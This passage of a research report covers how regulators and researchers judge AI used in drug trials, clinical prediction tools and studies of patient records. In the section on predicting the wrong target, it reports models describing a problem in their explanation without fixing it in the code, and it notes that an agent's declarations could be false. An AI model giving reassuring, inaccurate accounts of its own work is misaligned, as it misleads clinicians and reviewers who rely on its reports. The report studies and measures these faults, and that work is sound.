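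The trial may take four years, and the provider may replace the model in that time. Covington points out that a change to the model may require repeating the assessment. Most of the FDA's advice on maintaining models over time is about manufacturing, where a model keeps running for as long as the factory does. In a trial, the company can save all the notes and have one version of the model label every event at the end. The committee that monitors safety would still need provisional labels during the trial, and physicians could supply those.

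### AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool

An AI tool that reads medical data has already passed a similar assessment in both the US and Europe. Developers can apply to the FDA to have a tool "qualified", and any sponsor can then use it within the stated context without proving its credibility again. The draft lists AI that judges endpoints as one candidate for this route.

AIM-NASH, an AI tool made by PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat inflames and scars the liver. Trials depend on these scores to select patients and to judge whether a drug works, but pathologists often disagree about them. In a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, three pathologists scored the same biopsies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61 for fat, 0.52 for swollen cells, 0.48 for scarring and 0.33 for inflammation.

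The European Medicines Agency qualified AIM-NASH in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December. PathAI had trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who examined over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. Pulaski and colleagues then tested it on more than 1,400 biopsies from four completed trials and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. Expert pathologists who used the tool agreed with a panel's consensus more often on inflammation and swollen cells than those who did not, and no less often on fat and scarring. According to the European agency, one expert working with AIM-NASH gave less variable results than the usual consensus of three.

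The qualification covers only four features of one disease in clinical trials, not diagnosis in ordinary care. The model is locked, and a major change could require a new qualification. AIM-NASH reduces the number of readers from three to one, a pathologist who examines each slide, accepts or rejects the tool's scores and remains responsible for the result.

AIM-NASH is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for the stroke model. It was built for one task and takes one kind of image, and its developer controls every version. A rented language model has none of these advantages. The tests compared AIM-NASH with pathologists' opinions, so they show that it scores biopsies as a good panel would, but not whether the scores predict which patients will develop liver failure. That question is equally open when people do the scoring.

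### Predicted outcomes: covariate or control group

Some companies train models to predict how each trial patient would do on the control treatment, and often call the prediction a "digital twin". The safety of these predictions depends almost entirely on how the trial uses them.

In the cautious version, the trial keeps its randomised control group, and the analysis adjusts for each patient's predicted outcome as it would for age. If the prediction has a correlation of $r$ with the actual outcome, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about

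$$1 - r^2$$

With $r = 0.5$, the variance falls by a quarter, so 300 patients give about as much information as 400 would without the adjustment. If the model predicts poorly, $r$ is close to 0 and the trial loses almost no precision. Randomisation keeps the estimate valid, as it does with any prediction from data collected before treatment. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a positive opinion on PROCOVA, a procedure of this kind from the company Unlearn.AI, for phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcomes are measured on a continuous scale.

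The risky version replaces the control patients with predictions. Suppose the heart failure trial drops its placebo group and gives all 1,000 patients the drug. A model trained on older records predicts that 30% would have died or returned to hospital without it. Suppose also that the drug does nothing, and that the true figure is 25% because care has improved since those records were made. A test that compares the observed events with the predicted 30% will show a significant benefit about 95% of the time. Enrolling more patients would make this false result even more likely, because a larger sample measures the difference from the wrong prediction more precisely.

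Replacing control patients with predictions is easier to defend when the disease is rare and deadly. If 95% of patients die within a year and a drug halves that, an error of five percentage points in the prediction changes little. US regulations already accept comparisons with past patients in such cases. A trial can also keep some real controls by randomising two patients to the drug for every one to the control. Researchers can then check the predictions against the real controls. If the analysis uses the predictions only as a covariate, the result is as valid as it would be without them, but counting predicted patients as extra controls brings back some of the bias.

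### Rules in Europe and Britain

In a September 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency weighs the risk to patients and the impact on regulators' decisions, much as the FDA weighs consequence and influence. Unlike the FDA's draft, the paper covers drug discovery. The agency regards the risk at that stage as generally low, but expects companies to apply the principles for later research if discovery results become part of the evidence for approval.

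The paper is strictest about pivotal trials, the late trials on which approval mainly depends. Before anyone opens the data to test a hypothesis, the company should lock the models and data preparation steps and document both in the statistical analysis plan. If it then makes an unplanned change, the agency regards the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. The agency does not accept models that keep learning during the trial, and any modification requires talking to regulators and amending the plan. The agency also wants a test on newly collected data from patients like those in the trial, so the 600 old cases in the stroke example might not be enough.

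This extends prespecification to the model. It works well for AIM-NASH but poorly for a hosted language model, because the provider can change the model under the same name and the sponsor would then break the lock without knowing it. Running an open model on the sponsor's own server avoids the problem, and having a hosted model label all the events in one short period reduces it.

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, good documentation of data and management of a model over its whole life. Becaris Publishing summarises one as calling for evaluation of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, and not only the algorithm's accuracy. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*,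 a law firm's commentary, says the principles signal later guidance but are not formal guidance themselves. They contain no thresholds, so a company couldn't use them to decide whether 95% sensitivity is enough. EMA reports that EU guidelines based on its reflection paper are under way. The EU's AI Act will probably add little, since most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside its rules for high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

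The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, sets much more specific rules for manufacturing. In critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, it would bar models that keep learning after deployment and models with variable output, including generative AI. Companies could use language models for other manufacturing tasks if trained staff take responsibility for the outputs. A model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

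Annex 22 doesn't apply to trials, but a similar rule would exclude the stroke model no matter how accurate it was. Requiring the same output for the same input is reasonable for a machine that inspects a million identical vials, but much less reasonable for a model that reads a few hundred ambiguous medical histories.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service should fund, so it often compares drugs that no trial has compared directly. In *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), NICE accepts AI only where there is "demonstrable value from doing so". If more explainable methods might be adequate, NICE says companies should present those first and treat a less transparent one as a supplement. It also says they should declare and explain any use of AI, and that AI should support human involvement, not replace it.

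NICE considers estimating treatment effects an especially risky use of AI, and wants companies to check the estimates against other methods and the clinical evidence. Ideally, an independent party would also run simulations that the company has specified in advance, without seeing the outcomes, to show that a machine-learning method works in similar settings. Such simulations would have exposed the invalid test in the hospital ward trial, and they make sense for human-written methods too. NICE also mentions AI-generated control groups as an option where a placebo would be unethical, but makes clear that listing a use is not an endorsement.

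| | FDA draft | EMA reflection paper | Annex 22 draft | NICE statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Drug development and manufacturing, except discovery | A medicine's whole life, including discovery | Manufacturing | Evidence for funding decisions |
| Opaque models | No preferred technique | Acceptable if transparent ones perform worse | Record what drove each result in tests for critical uses | Present explainable methods first |
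| Models that keep learning | Monitor, and retest after changes | Not in pivotal trials | Not in critical uses | No specific rule |
| Language models | No separate rule | May draft product information under close supervision | Not in critical uses | Possible uses listed, none endorsed |

The FDA judges an AI model for its stated use and is fairly indifferent to the technique behind it. NICE and the European Medicines Agency prefer methods that people can understand, and Annex 22 excludes some techniques. For a company seeking approval in both the US and the EU, the European requirement that a model be locked is probably the most important constraint, since a model that meets it would have few problems with the FDA.

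### Whether AI-written methods should face a stricter test

If a method's origin doesn't matter as long as the method passes, a stricter test for AI would sometimes keep a worse human method in use. It would also discourage disclosure. Few authors disclose their use of AI even now, and a sponsor who expected extra scrutiny would have another reason not to. Annex 22 holds AI to the same standard as existing practice in one respect, by requiring a model to match the process it replaces.

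The case for stricter scrutiny of AI-written analysis programs is mainly that passing the same review may be weaker evidence that a program is correct. Suppose people write 1,000 programs, of which 50 contain a serious error. Reviewers know the usual human mistakes and catch 40, so 10 faulty programs get through, about 1% of those approved. If a model also writes 1,000 programs with 50 serious errors, but in less familiar places, reviewers might catch only 25. About 2.6% of the approved programs would then be faulty, even though the review and the error rate were the same. If the model made only 20 errors and reviewers caught half of them, the share would again be about 1%. Whether stricter scrutiny is needed therefore depends on how many errors the model makes and how many reviewers catch, and nobody appears to have measured either for trial programs.

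Shared errors are a more serious worry, because they weaken the protection that a second trial gives. A useless drug normally has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of showing a benefit in two independent trials. If both trials use the stroke model that misses more strokes in the drug group, each has a 37% chance of a false benefit, and the chance that both do is about 1 in 7. Human methods can share errors too, since most drug companies run their analyses in the same commercial package, SAS, but SAS has had decades of testing and its functions don't change without notice. A stronger argument for treating AI and human methods equally is that sponsors can avoid sharing the error by using physicians or a model from another developer in the second trial. Regulators could reasonably ask for this without holding AI to a higher standard in general.

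Critics also worry that a model can write more analyses in an afternoon than a reviewer can read in a year. This is a limited problem for randomised trials, because every trial still needs patients, who take years to recruit. Simulation also reduces the effort of checking analyses, as well as writing them. The problem is much more serious for studies of existing records, where an extra analysis needs no new data and almost no effort.

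The objection that AI is opaque applies to a model that reads notes, but not to a frozen program, which anyone can inspect. Even for the model, opacity isn't enough to rule out its use. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials showed that it does, and physicians on a committee can't fully explain their judgements either. But opacity removes one way of checking the model, so a sponsor has to make up for it with more testing in the exact context of use. The stroke model would need its 600 cases and a sample from the new trial even if it were more accurate than the committee.

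A method should therefore meet the same performance standard whether a person or an AI wrote it, though the evidence needed to show that it does can differ. Regulators still have a good reason to ask whether AI was involved, because reviewers can use the answer to decide which mistakes to look for and to learn whether an earlier trial used the same model.

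## Clinical validation of prediction and diagnostic tools written by AI

A trial's analysis program is used once, on one set of patients, but a prediction or diagnostic tool may run for years on patients its developers never saw, so the developers have to show more than that the code is correct. One example is a score that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, based partly on the level of lactate in the blood. The tool has analytical validity if it measures or calculates what it is supposed to. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and the numbers differ by a factor of nine, so a program that confuses the units lacks analytical validity even if its formula is good. The tool has clinical validity if its output is associated with the disease, which here means that patients with high scores get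 sepsis more often. It has clinical utility if patients fare better when staff use it.

A tool can have both kinds of validity and no utility. Around 2000, many South Koreans began adding an ultrasound scan of the thyroid to their routine cancer screening. The scans found real nodules, and biopsies confirmed cancers. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer 15 times as often as in 1993, yet the death rate from the disease had not changed. Most of the extra cancers would probably never have harmed anyone, but nearly all the patients were treated, and many now need hormone tablets for life.

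A tool that misses many cases can still benefit patients. In the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, 45 hospital wards switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order. The alert used qSOFA, a crude score that is based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness and misses many cases. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to benefit, and a developer who claims a benefit needs a study of patients whose doctors used the tool.

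### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a sepsis tool flags 85% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows the tool's results for 1,000 patients in an intensive care unit, where 20% have sepsis, and 1,000 on an ordinary ward, where 2% do.

| | 20% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
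| True alarms | 170 | 17 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 68% | 15% |

Whether 98 false alarms are a fair price for 17 true ones depends on what staff do after an alarm. Statisticians express this as net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{patients}} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{patients}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the lowest risk of sepsis at which a doctor would think the response worthwhile. If the response is a blood test, $p$ might be 5%, so a false alarm does a nineteenth as much harm as a true alarm does good. The net benefit on the ordinary ward is then 0.012, compared with 0 for testing nobody and -0.032 for testing everybody. If the response is a course of strong antibiotics and $p$ is 20%, the net benefit is -0.0075, and the ward would do better without the tool.

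These figures all depend on the cut-off that triggers an alarm. Researchers usually summarise a tool's ability to rank ill patients above others (its discrimination) with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

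If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk will have the event. Code can easily spoil calibration without affecting the AUROC. When only 2% of patients die, a model can be 98% accurate by predicting that everyone survives, so programmers often weight the deaths to count as much as the survivors. A patient with a true risk of 2% then gets a prediction of about 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets about 84%. Patients are still ranked in the same order, but a doctor who acts on the percentages would treat almost everybody.

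### Epic's sepsis models

Developers begin with internal validation, which tests the tool on patients from the same source as those used to build it. They may hold back a fifth of the patients for testing, or use cross-validation, in which each fifth serves once as the test group. External validation uses patients from places or periods not used to build the tool. This is a harder test because hospitals differ in their patients, laboratory machines and record-keeping.

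Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, built a sepsis model that hundreds of them adopted. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Across outside tests its AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's other prediction tools also had lower and more variable results in outside tests than in the company's own.

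The first sepsis model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's best predictions came too late to help. This problem can go unnoticed because the model updates its predictions throughout a patient's stay, and many studies judge it by the patient's highest score, which may come after treatment has begun.

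Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital now trains the model on its own records, and the model uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. That is a real improvement, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many alarms, most of them false. Because each hospital's copy is a different model, good results at four health systems are evidence for Epic's method but only indirect evidence for the copy at a fifth. No randomised trial appears to have shown that the new version saves lives.

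Hospitals that ask an AI agent to write their own tools will be in much the same position, with a new model at every site.

### Two coding mistakes that leak data

Data leakage occurs when developers build a model using information from the test data, or from after the time of prediction, which inflates the model's measured accuracy. An AI agent can introduce leakage in code that runs without errors.

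The classic mistake is to choose the inputs before splitting the data. Suppose an agent has 5,000 gene measurements for each patient. It keeps the 100 most strongly related to the disease, then sets aside some patients for testing, even though their data helped to choose the genes. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulated this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, using 50 patients and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to the outcome. Cross-validation after the selection gave an error rate of 3%, when the true rate was 50%.

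A reviewer can find this mistake by checking the order of the steps. A more reliable test is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and rerun the whole program, including the selection. The shuffled outcomes can't be predicted, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A much higher AUROC means that information from the test data has leaked into training. External validation will also reveal the mistake, because genes selected by chance won't predict outcomes in other patients.

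The other mistake is to use information that doesn't exist yet when the tool has to make its prediction. For example, length of stay is a strong predictor of death and appears in old records, but it isn't known at admission. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make this mistake. It gave models simulated hospital records and asked for the highest possible AUROC in predicting death, without specifying when the prediction would be made. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both used information from after admission in all ten of their runs. When the prompt told them to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither did so in any of ten runs. In a separate test through a chat window, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the mistake under both prompts.

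Adding one sentence to the prompt apparently prevents leakage in current models, though zero leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Older models did worse. In August 2026, GPT-4o still leaked in four of ten runs despite the instruction, and an older DeepSeek model leaked in nine of ten.

This kind of leak is hard to detect from the AUROC. In 430,731 real admissions to one American hospital, leaked information raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. The precision-recall curve depends on how many of the flagged patients die. A leaderboard based on AUROC would therefore present an unusable model as a slight improvement.

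External validation won't expose this leak either, because every hospital's old records include the length of stay. The tool would perform well on records from many countries but fail on new patients, whose length of stay isn't yet known. Reviewers therefore have to check when each input became available. Bao and colleagues wrote a program that traces every input to its source and time, then refits the model without the leaking inputs to measure how much they inflated its accuracy. When the researchers renamed length of stay as a "severity index", a filter based on names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none, while the program still caught it every time. But the program relies on the agent's declaration of where each input came from, so it would miss a false declaration. Independent clinicians also haven't yet checked the labels or the rules.

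### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can use only valid inputs and still not predict what its users need to know. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients most need extra support from a nurse. In its old records, the frailest patients often already had that support and stayed well because of it. A model trained on those records will rate frail patients as low-risk, and the hospital may withdraw their support.

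*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on writing code for problems of this kind. In the healthcare task, the code had to predict patients' costs without a support programme, for example by training only on patients who weren't in the programme. When the prompt left the aim implicit, the older models wrote suitable code in 0 of 180 attempts and the newer ones in 3 of 150. When the prompt explained in plain language how the programme affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models succeeded about 99% of the time and the older ones 57%.

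In 60 of the 150 attempts with the vaguer prompt, the newer models described the problem in their explanation but didn't fix it in the code. Some of the explanations stated this, so a careful reader would notice, but someone who reads only the explanation, looking for signs of expertise, might be reassured. The harm would probably have been small in this dataset, because only 0.9% of the patients were in the programme. It would be much larger for a treatment that most high-risk patients receive.

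Both experiments suggest that current models are much better at writing a prediction tool than at working out what it is for. Before an agent sees any data, a team should therefore write down when the prediction will be made, which decision it will inform and what care patients would otherwise get. Clinicians are usually better placed to do this than statisticians.

### AI-written models and human teams

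The most direct comparison with people uses four pregnancy-related tasks from the DREAM challenges, public contests in which research teams build prediction models and the organisers score them on hidden data. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) gave these tasks to eight general-purpose models. Each model received a description of the data and wrote one program in R and another in Python, with no chance to correct errors. The researchers ran the programs and compared the best one for each task with the human entries. The table gives the typical error in weeks for the two tasks about age, where lower is better, and the AUROC for the tasks about preterm birth.

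| Task | Best AI-written model | Median human team | Best human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy, from the mother's blood | 5.42 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Age of the placenta, from chemical marks on DNA | 1.12 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1.24 weeks |
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

On the placenta task, the AI-written program used ridge regression, a standard method for data with far more measurements than patients, and beat every team's entry. It needed a few hours of computing, while the three best teams had needed dozens. On the other tasks, the AI-written models did about as well as the median team, and the best team did significantly better than the models on two of them.

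The human teams and the AI competed under somewhat different conditions. Human teams working on preterm birth could use extra measurements and several samples per woman, and teams on most tasks could submit several versions and learn their scores. The AI's figures, however, are for whichever program did best on the test data, which slightly inflates them.

The University of California, San Francisco, where several of the researchers work, announced the study under a headline about accurate prediction of preterm birth (Gadye (2026), in *AI Bots Accurately Analyze Big Data Set to Predict Preterm Birth*). The model's AUROC of 0.57 doesn't support that claim and is too low for hospital use. It means that, given one woman who delivered early and one who didn't, the model would assign the higher risk to the one who delivered early 57% of the time.

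Four of the eight models completed no task at all. Among the other four, 14 of 16 R programs worked but only 7 of 16 Python programs did. The Python programs often failed because they couldn't download or read the data. These results are weak evidence about current agents, which can read an error message and try again. Sarwal and colleagues also report that none of the successful models leaked test data, but the prompt had told them how to divide the data, which removed most of the opportunity. According to UCSF, the organisers of the bacteria challenge tested more than 300 teams' models on two datasets that had not been available before. That is good external validation, but nobody appears to have tried the AI-written models on new pregnancies since.

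*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians request imaging tools in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote and improved the models over up to 30 rounds, without access to the final test images. One task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A clinician warned that many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a model might learn to spot the drain instead. Claude trained a second model to recognise drains and used it to reduce the problem. On X-rays without a drain from a Japanese hospital, the AUROC for a collapsed lung rose from 0.70 to 0.90, and it improved in every other group of patients too.

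Drains are common everywhere, so ordinary external validation could have missed this shortcut. The clinician's warning prompted the right test. The agent's user guide warns against using the tool on patients who already have a drain. But it sets the default cut-off to favour specificity, at about 60% sensitivity. The guide justifies this by stating that a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to favour sensitivity instead. The study did not compare the agent with human developers, and three of the six clinicians who tried the system wanted extensive external testing before clinical use.

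*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* gives the model a smaller role. GPT-5 proposes simple rules, and ordinary code tests each one on patient data and discards the weak ones. GPT-5 never sees an individual record. Across eight tasks, the resulting checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 when the model wrote them without the tests. One checklist predicts deaths from cystic fibrosis, a disease that damages the lungs. It gives a point for each of the following:

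- lung function at or below 50% of the expected level
- lung function at or below 30%
- a fall of at least 15% from the best level in five years
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

Two points mean high risk. Anyone with lung function at or below 30% gets two points for that alone, so the checklist identifies everyone that an older rule, lung function below 30%, would identify, and others as well.

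The researchers built checklists using data from British patients and tested them on Canadian patients. The checklists discriminated better than existing rules for considering a lung transplant. Another set of checklists predicted deaths better than two established intensive care scores in patients from a different source. These are proper external validations, but they compared the checklists with older tools. One of the intensive care scores dates from 1984, and doctors designed the other, SOFA, to describe organ failure rather than to predict death. No one has yet tested whether patients do better when doctors use any of these AI-written tools.

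### Checklists for each stage

Researchers have published guidelines for most stages from a first model to a randomised trial. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers the building and testing of prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers first use in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. All four list what authors should report. Readers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased.

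| Guideline | Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building a prediction model or testing it, internally or externally | Describe the patients, inputs, outcome, sample size, missing data and model; report discrimination and calibration; address fairness; say whether others can get the data and code |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging a prediction study | Rate the patients and data, inputs, outcome and analysis, separately for how researchers built the model and how they tested it; check that every input is available when the tool will be used |
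| STARD-AI | Comparing a diagnostic tool with a trusted standard | Describe the tool's version and cut-off, where the test data came from and how researchers kept them apart from the training data; report the full table of right and wrong results |
| DECIDE-AI | Small studies in live care | Describe the users and their training, how often they followed the tool, its errors, any harm and any changes to it during the study |
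| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of an AI tool | State the version, how staff collected the inputs and handled poor ones, how the output influenced decisions, and what errors occurred |

Of the five, only CONSORT-AI covers studies that can properly establish clinical utility. A model can be useless or have data leakage even if its TRIPOD+AI report is complete, though the report should include enough detail for a reader to notice. None of the five appears to address whether an AI agent wrote the tool. This omission matters less for these tools than for a trial's analysis, because a tool's performance on new patients doesn't depend on who wrote it.

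Agents could help apply these guidelines. Bao and colleagues turned some of the principles behind TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI into automatic checks. One check reports accuracy separately for each hospital. Across 12 Chinese hospitals, the AUROC was 0.925 overall but 0.866 at the worst site. They chose the cut-offs for passing themselves, since neither guideline sets any. Automatic checks also can't establish whether the outcome was the right one to predict.

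### How the FDA reviews devices

A tool that a company sells for diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The FDA divides devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk), and has three main routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that most AI devices took the 510(k) route and that radiology has the largest share. Makers can often pass a 510(k) review with a study of accuracy on existing images, so clearance is better evidence of validity than of benefit to patients. Some software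 never goes through review, such as Epic's first sepsis model, which reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

A maker can also ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device by describing those changes and the tests they must pass. This works much like an adaptive trial and suits a model that the maker expects to retrain every year.

These routes fit a frozen model that an agent wrote, since it behaves like any other software. They fit less well when the device itself runs on generative AI, which can produce many different answers. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any such device. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might authorise one and invited comments until 19 October. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is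 neither guidance nor a change of policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a competency-based approach, modelled on how doctors train, qualify and practise under supervision. A device would first be tested on reusable benchmarks of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. It would then need clinical confirmation, which could include tests on past patients' data, actors playing patients, prospective studies or shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside ordinary care without affecting it. The agency would still judge the finished device for its intended use, and the evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

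Shadow deployment is a good test of clinical validity because the device runs on data from real patients and can't use information from the future. It can't establish clinical utility, since nobody acts on the output. Of the options listed, only a prospective study in which staff use the device could establish utility.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to follow through. Epic's first model is a reason for caution, because hundreds of hospitals used it for years before outside researchers looked for its weakness and found it. Monitoring works only if someone is required to do it and to publish the results.

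Many devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. Under the proposals, the developer of that model could voluntarily file confidential information about it with the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file with permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product, and that formal policy may be months or years away. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

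Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable when a company sells a device to a hospital. It is harder to apply when a radiologist builds a tool with an agent, as the clinicians in Zhao and colleagues' study could, because the radiologist is then both developer and doctor and may be no better able than any other user to check the code.

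## Studies of existing patient data produced in large numbers

A prediction tool only has to be right about who will fall ill, but a study of whether a drug or habit changes people's health must also establish the cause. Existing patient records are weak evidence of cause because nobody assigned the drug or habit at random. Studies that use these records are also the easiest for AI to produce, since they need no new patients.

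### How records mislead

Suppose a heart failure drug has no effect on survival. A hospital's records cover 1,000 frail patients, of whom 40% die within a year, and 1,000 robust patients, of whom 10% die. Doctors prescribe the drug to 600 of the robust patients but only 200 of the frail ones. As a result, 17.5% of treated patients die, compared with 30% of untreated patients, and the drug seems to prevent about two in five deaths. Frailty is a confounder here because it affects both who gets the drug and who dies.

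If the records include frailty, an analyst can compare frail patients with frail patients, and the false benefit disappears. Matching and regression do this for many characteristics. But *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions* points out that these methods rely on analysts knowing every confounder and measuring it properly, which randomisation does not. More data doesn't correct for a missing or poorly measured confounder, since two million patients would give the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval.

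Selection is another source of error. A study of everyone currently taking a drug leaves out those who died early or stopped because of side effects, so the remaining users look healthy. This probably explains part of the false benefit of hormones in the Nurses' Health Study.

Analysts can also start follow-up at the wrong time. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital, and half of them will collect a useless drug after 90 days if they are still alive. In both halves, 10% die in the first 90 days and 10% of the survivors die later in the year. Of the 450 who collect the drug, 45 die, or 10%. A careless analyst puts everybody else in the untreated group, including the 50 who died before they could collect the drug, and counts 145 deaths among 550 people, or 26%. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients had to survive 90 days to count as treated.

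### Target trial emulation

In 2016 Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed that researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, then copy each part as closely as the records allow, an approach called target trial emulation. The table shows how a team might use insurance records to compare two heart failure drugs, A and B.

| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Emulation |
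|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who left hospital in the past two weeks after treatment for heart failure | The same, identified by diagnosis codes |
| Treatments | Start drug A or drug B | A first prescription for A or B, with neither in the previous year |
| Assignment | Random | Match each patient on A with one on B who was about as likely to be given A |
| Time zero | Day of randomisation | Day of the first prescription |
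| Follow-up | One year | One year, or until the patient changes insurer |
| Outcome | Death or readmission for heart failure | Death records and hospital bills |
| Estimand | Effect of being assigned to A, even if patients stop | Effect of starting A, even if patients stop |

Comparing two drugs is usually safer than comparing a drug with no treatment, because untreated patients tend to differ more from treated ones. Including only patients with a first prescription avoids selecting those who survived earlier treatment. Starting follow-up for everyone at time zero, when they are eligible and begin treatment, prevents immortal time bias. But the emulation can't adjust for frailty if the records don't include it.

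The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested how well this works by emulating 32 trials in three US insurance databases. The researchers registered their protocols before the analysis. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, they chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria appeared in insurance claims. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports an overall correlation of 0.82 between emulated and trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for emulations that closely copied their trial's design and 0.53 for the others, though the researchers made this split after they knew the results.

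A later analysis attributed much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some started treatment in hospital, which insurance claims don't record. Some made patients stop an existing drug at randomisation, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care, and some tested drugs that take a long time to work.

Results from a broader set of studies are less impressive. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, with the trials they emulated. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 that emulated their trials most closely. In 79% of pairs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but imprecise studies easily meet that criterion. The pairs came from 49 publications, only 17 of which had a publicly registered protocol.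 *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025) cites a study that tried to emulate three diabetes trials in a Japanese database and agreed with none of them.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* therefore treats an emulation as supporting evidence alongside a trial and as a hypothesis where no trial exists. That seems right for most emulations. Researchers can check some signs of a close emulation in advance, such as whether treatment starts in hospital, but they can't check for a confounder that nobody recorded.

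### Agents that run these studies

Much of the work in an emulation is translating a protocol into the codes and tables of a particular database. Models do this fairly well when the format is standard. *From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns a written study description into a structured form, a person reviews the form, and ordinary code converts it into an analysis program. Eight models got 93% to 97% of the main settings right for 15 published studies that used the standard tools, and 82% to 95% for 15 that didn't. The hardest setting was the follow-up window, which two of the smaller models got right only 53% of the time on the second set. A wrong window can reintroduce immortal time bias.

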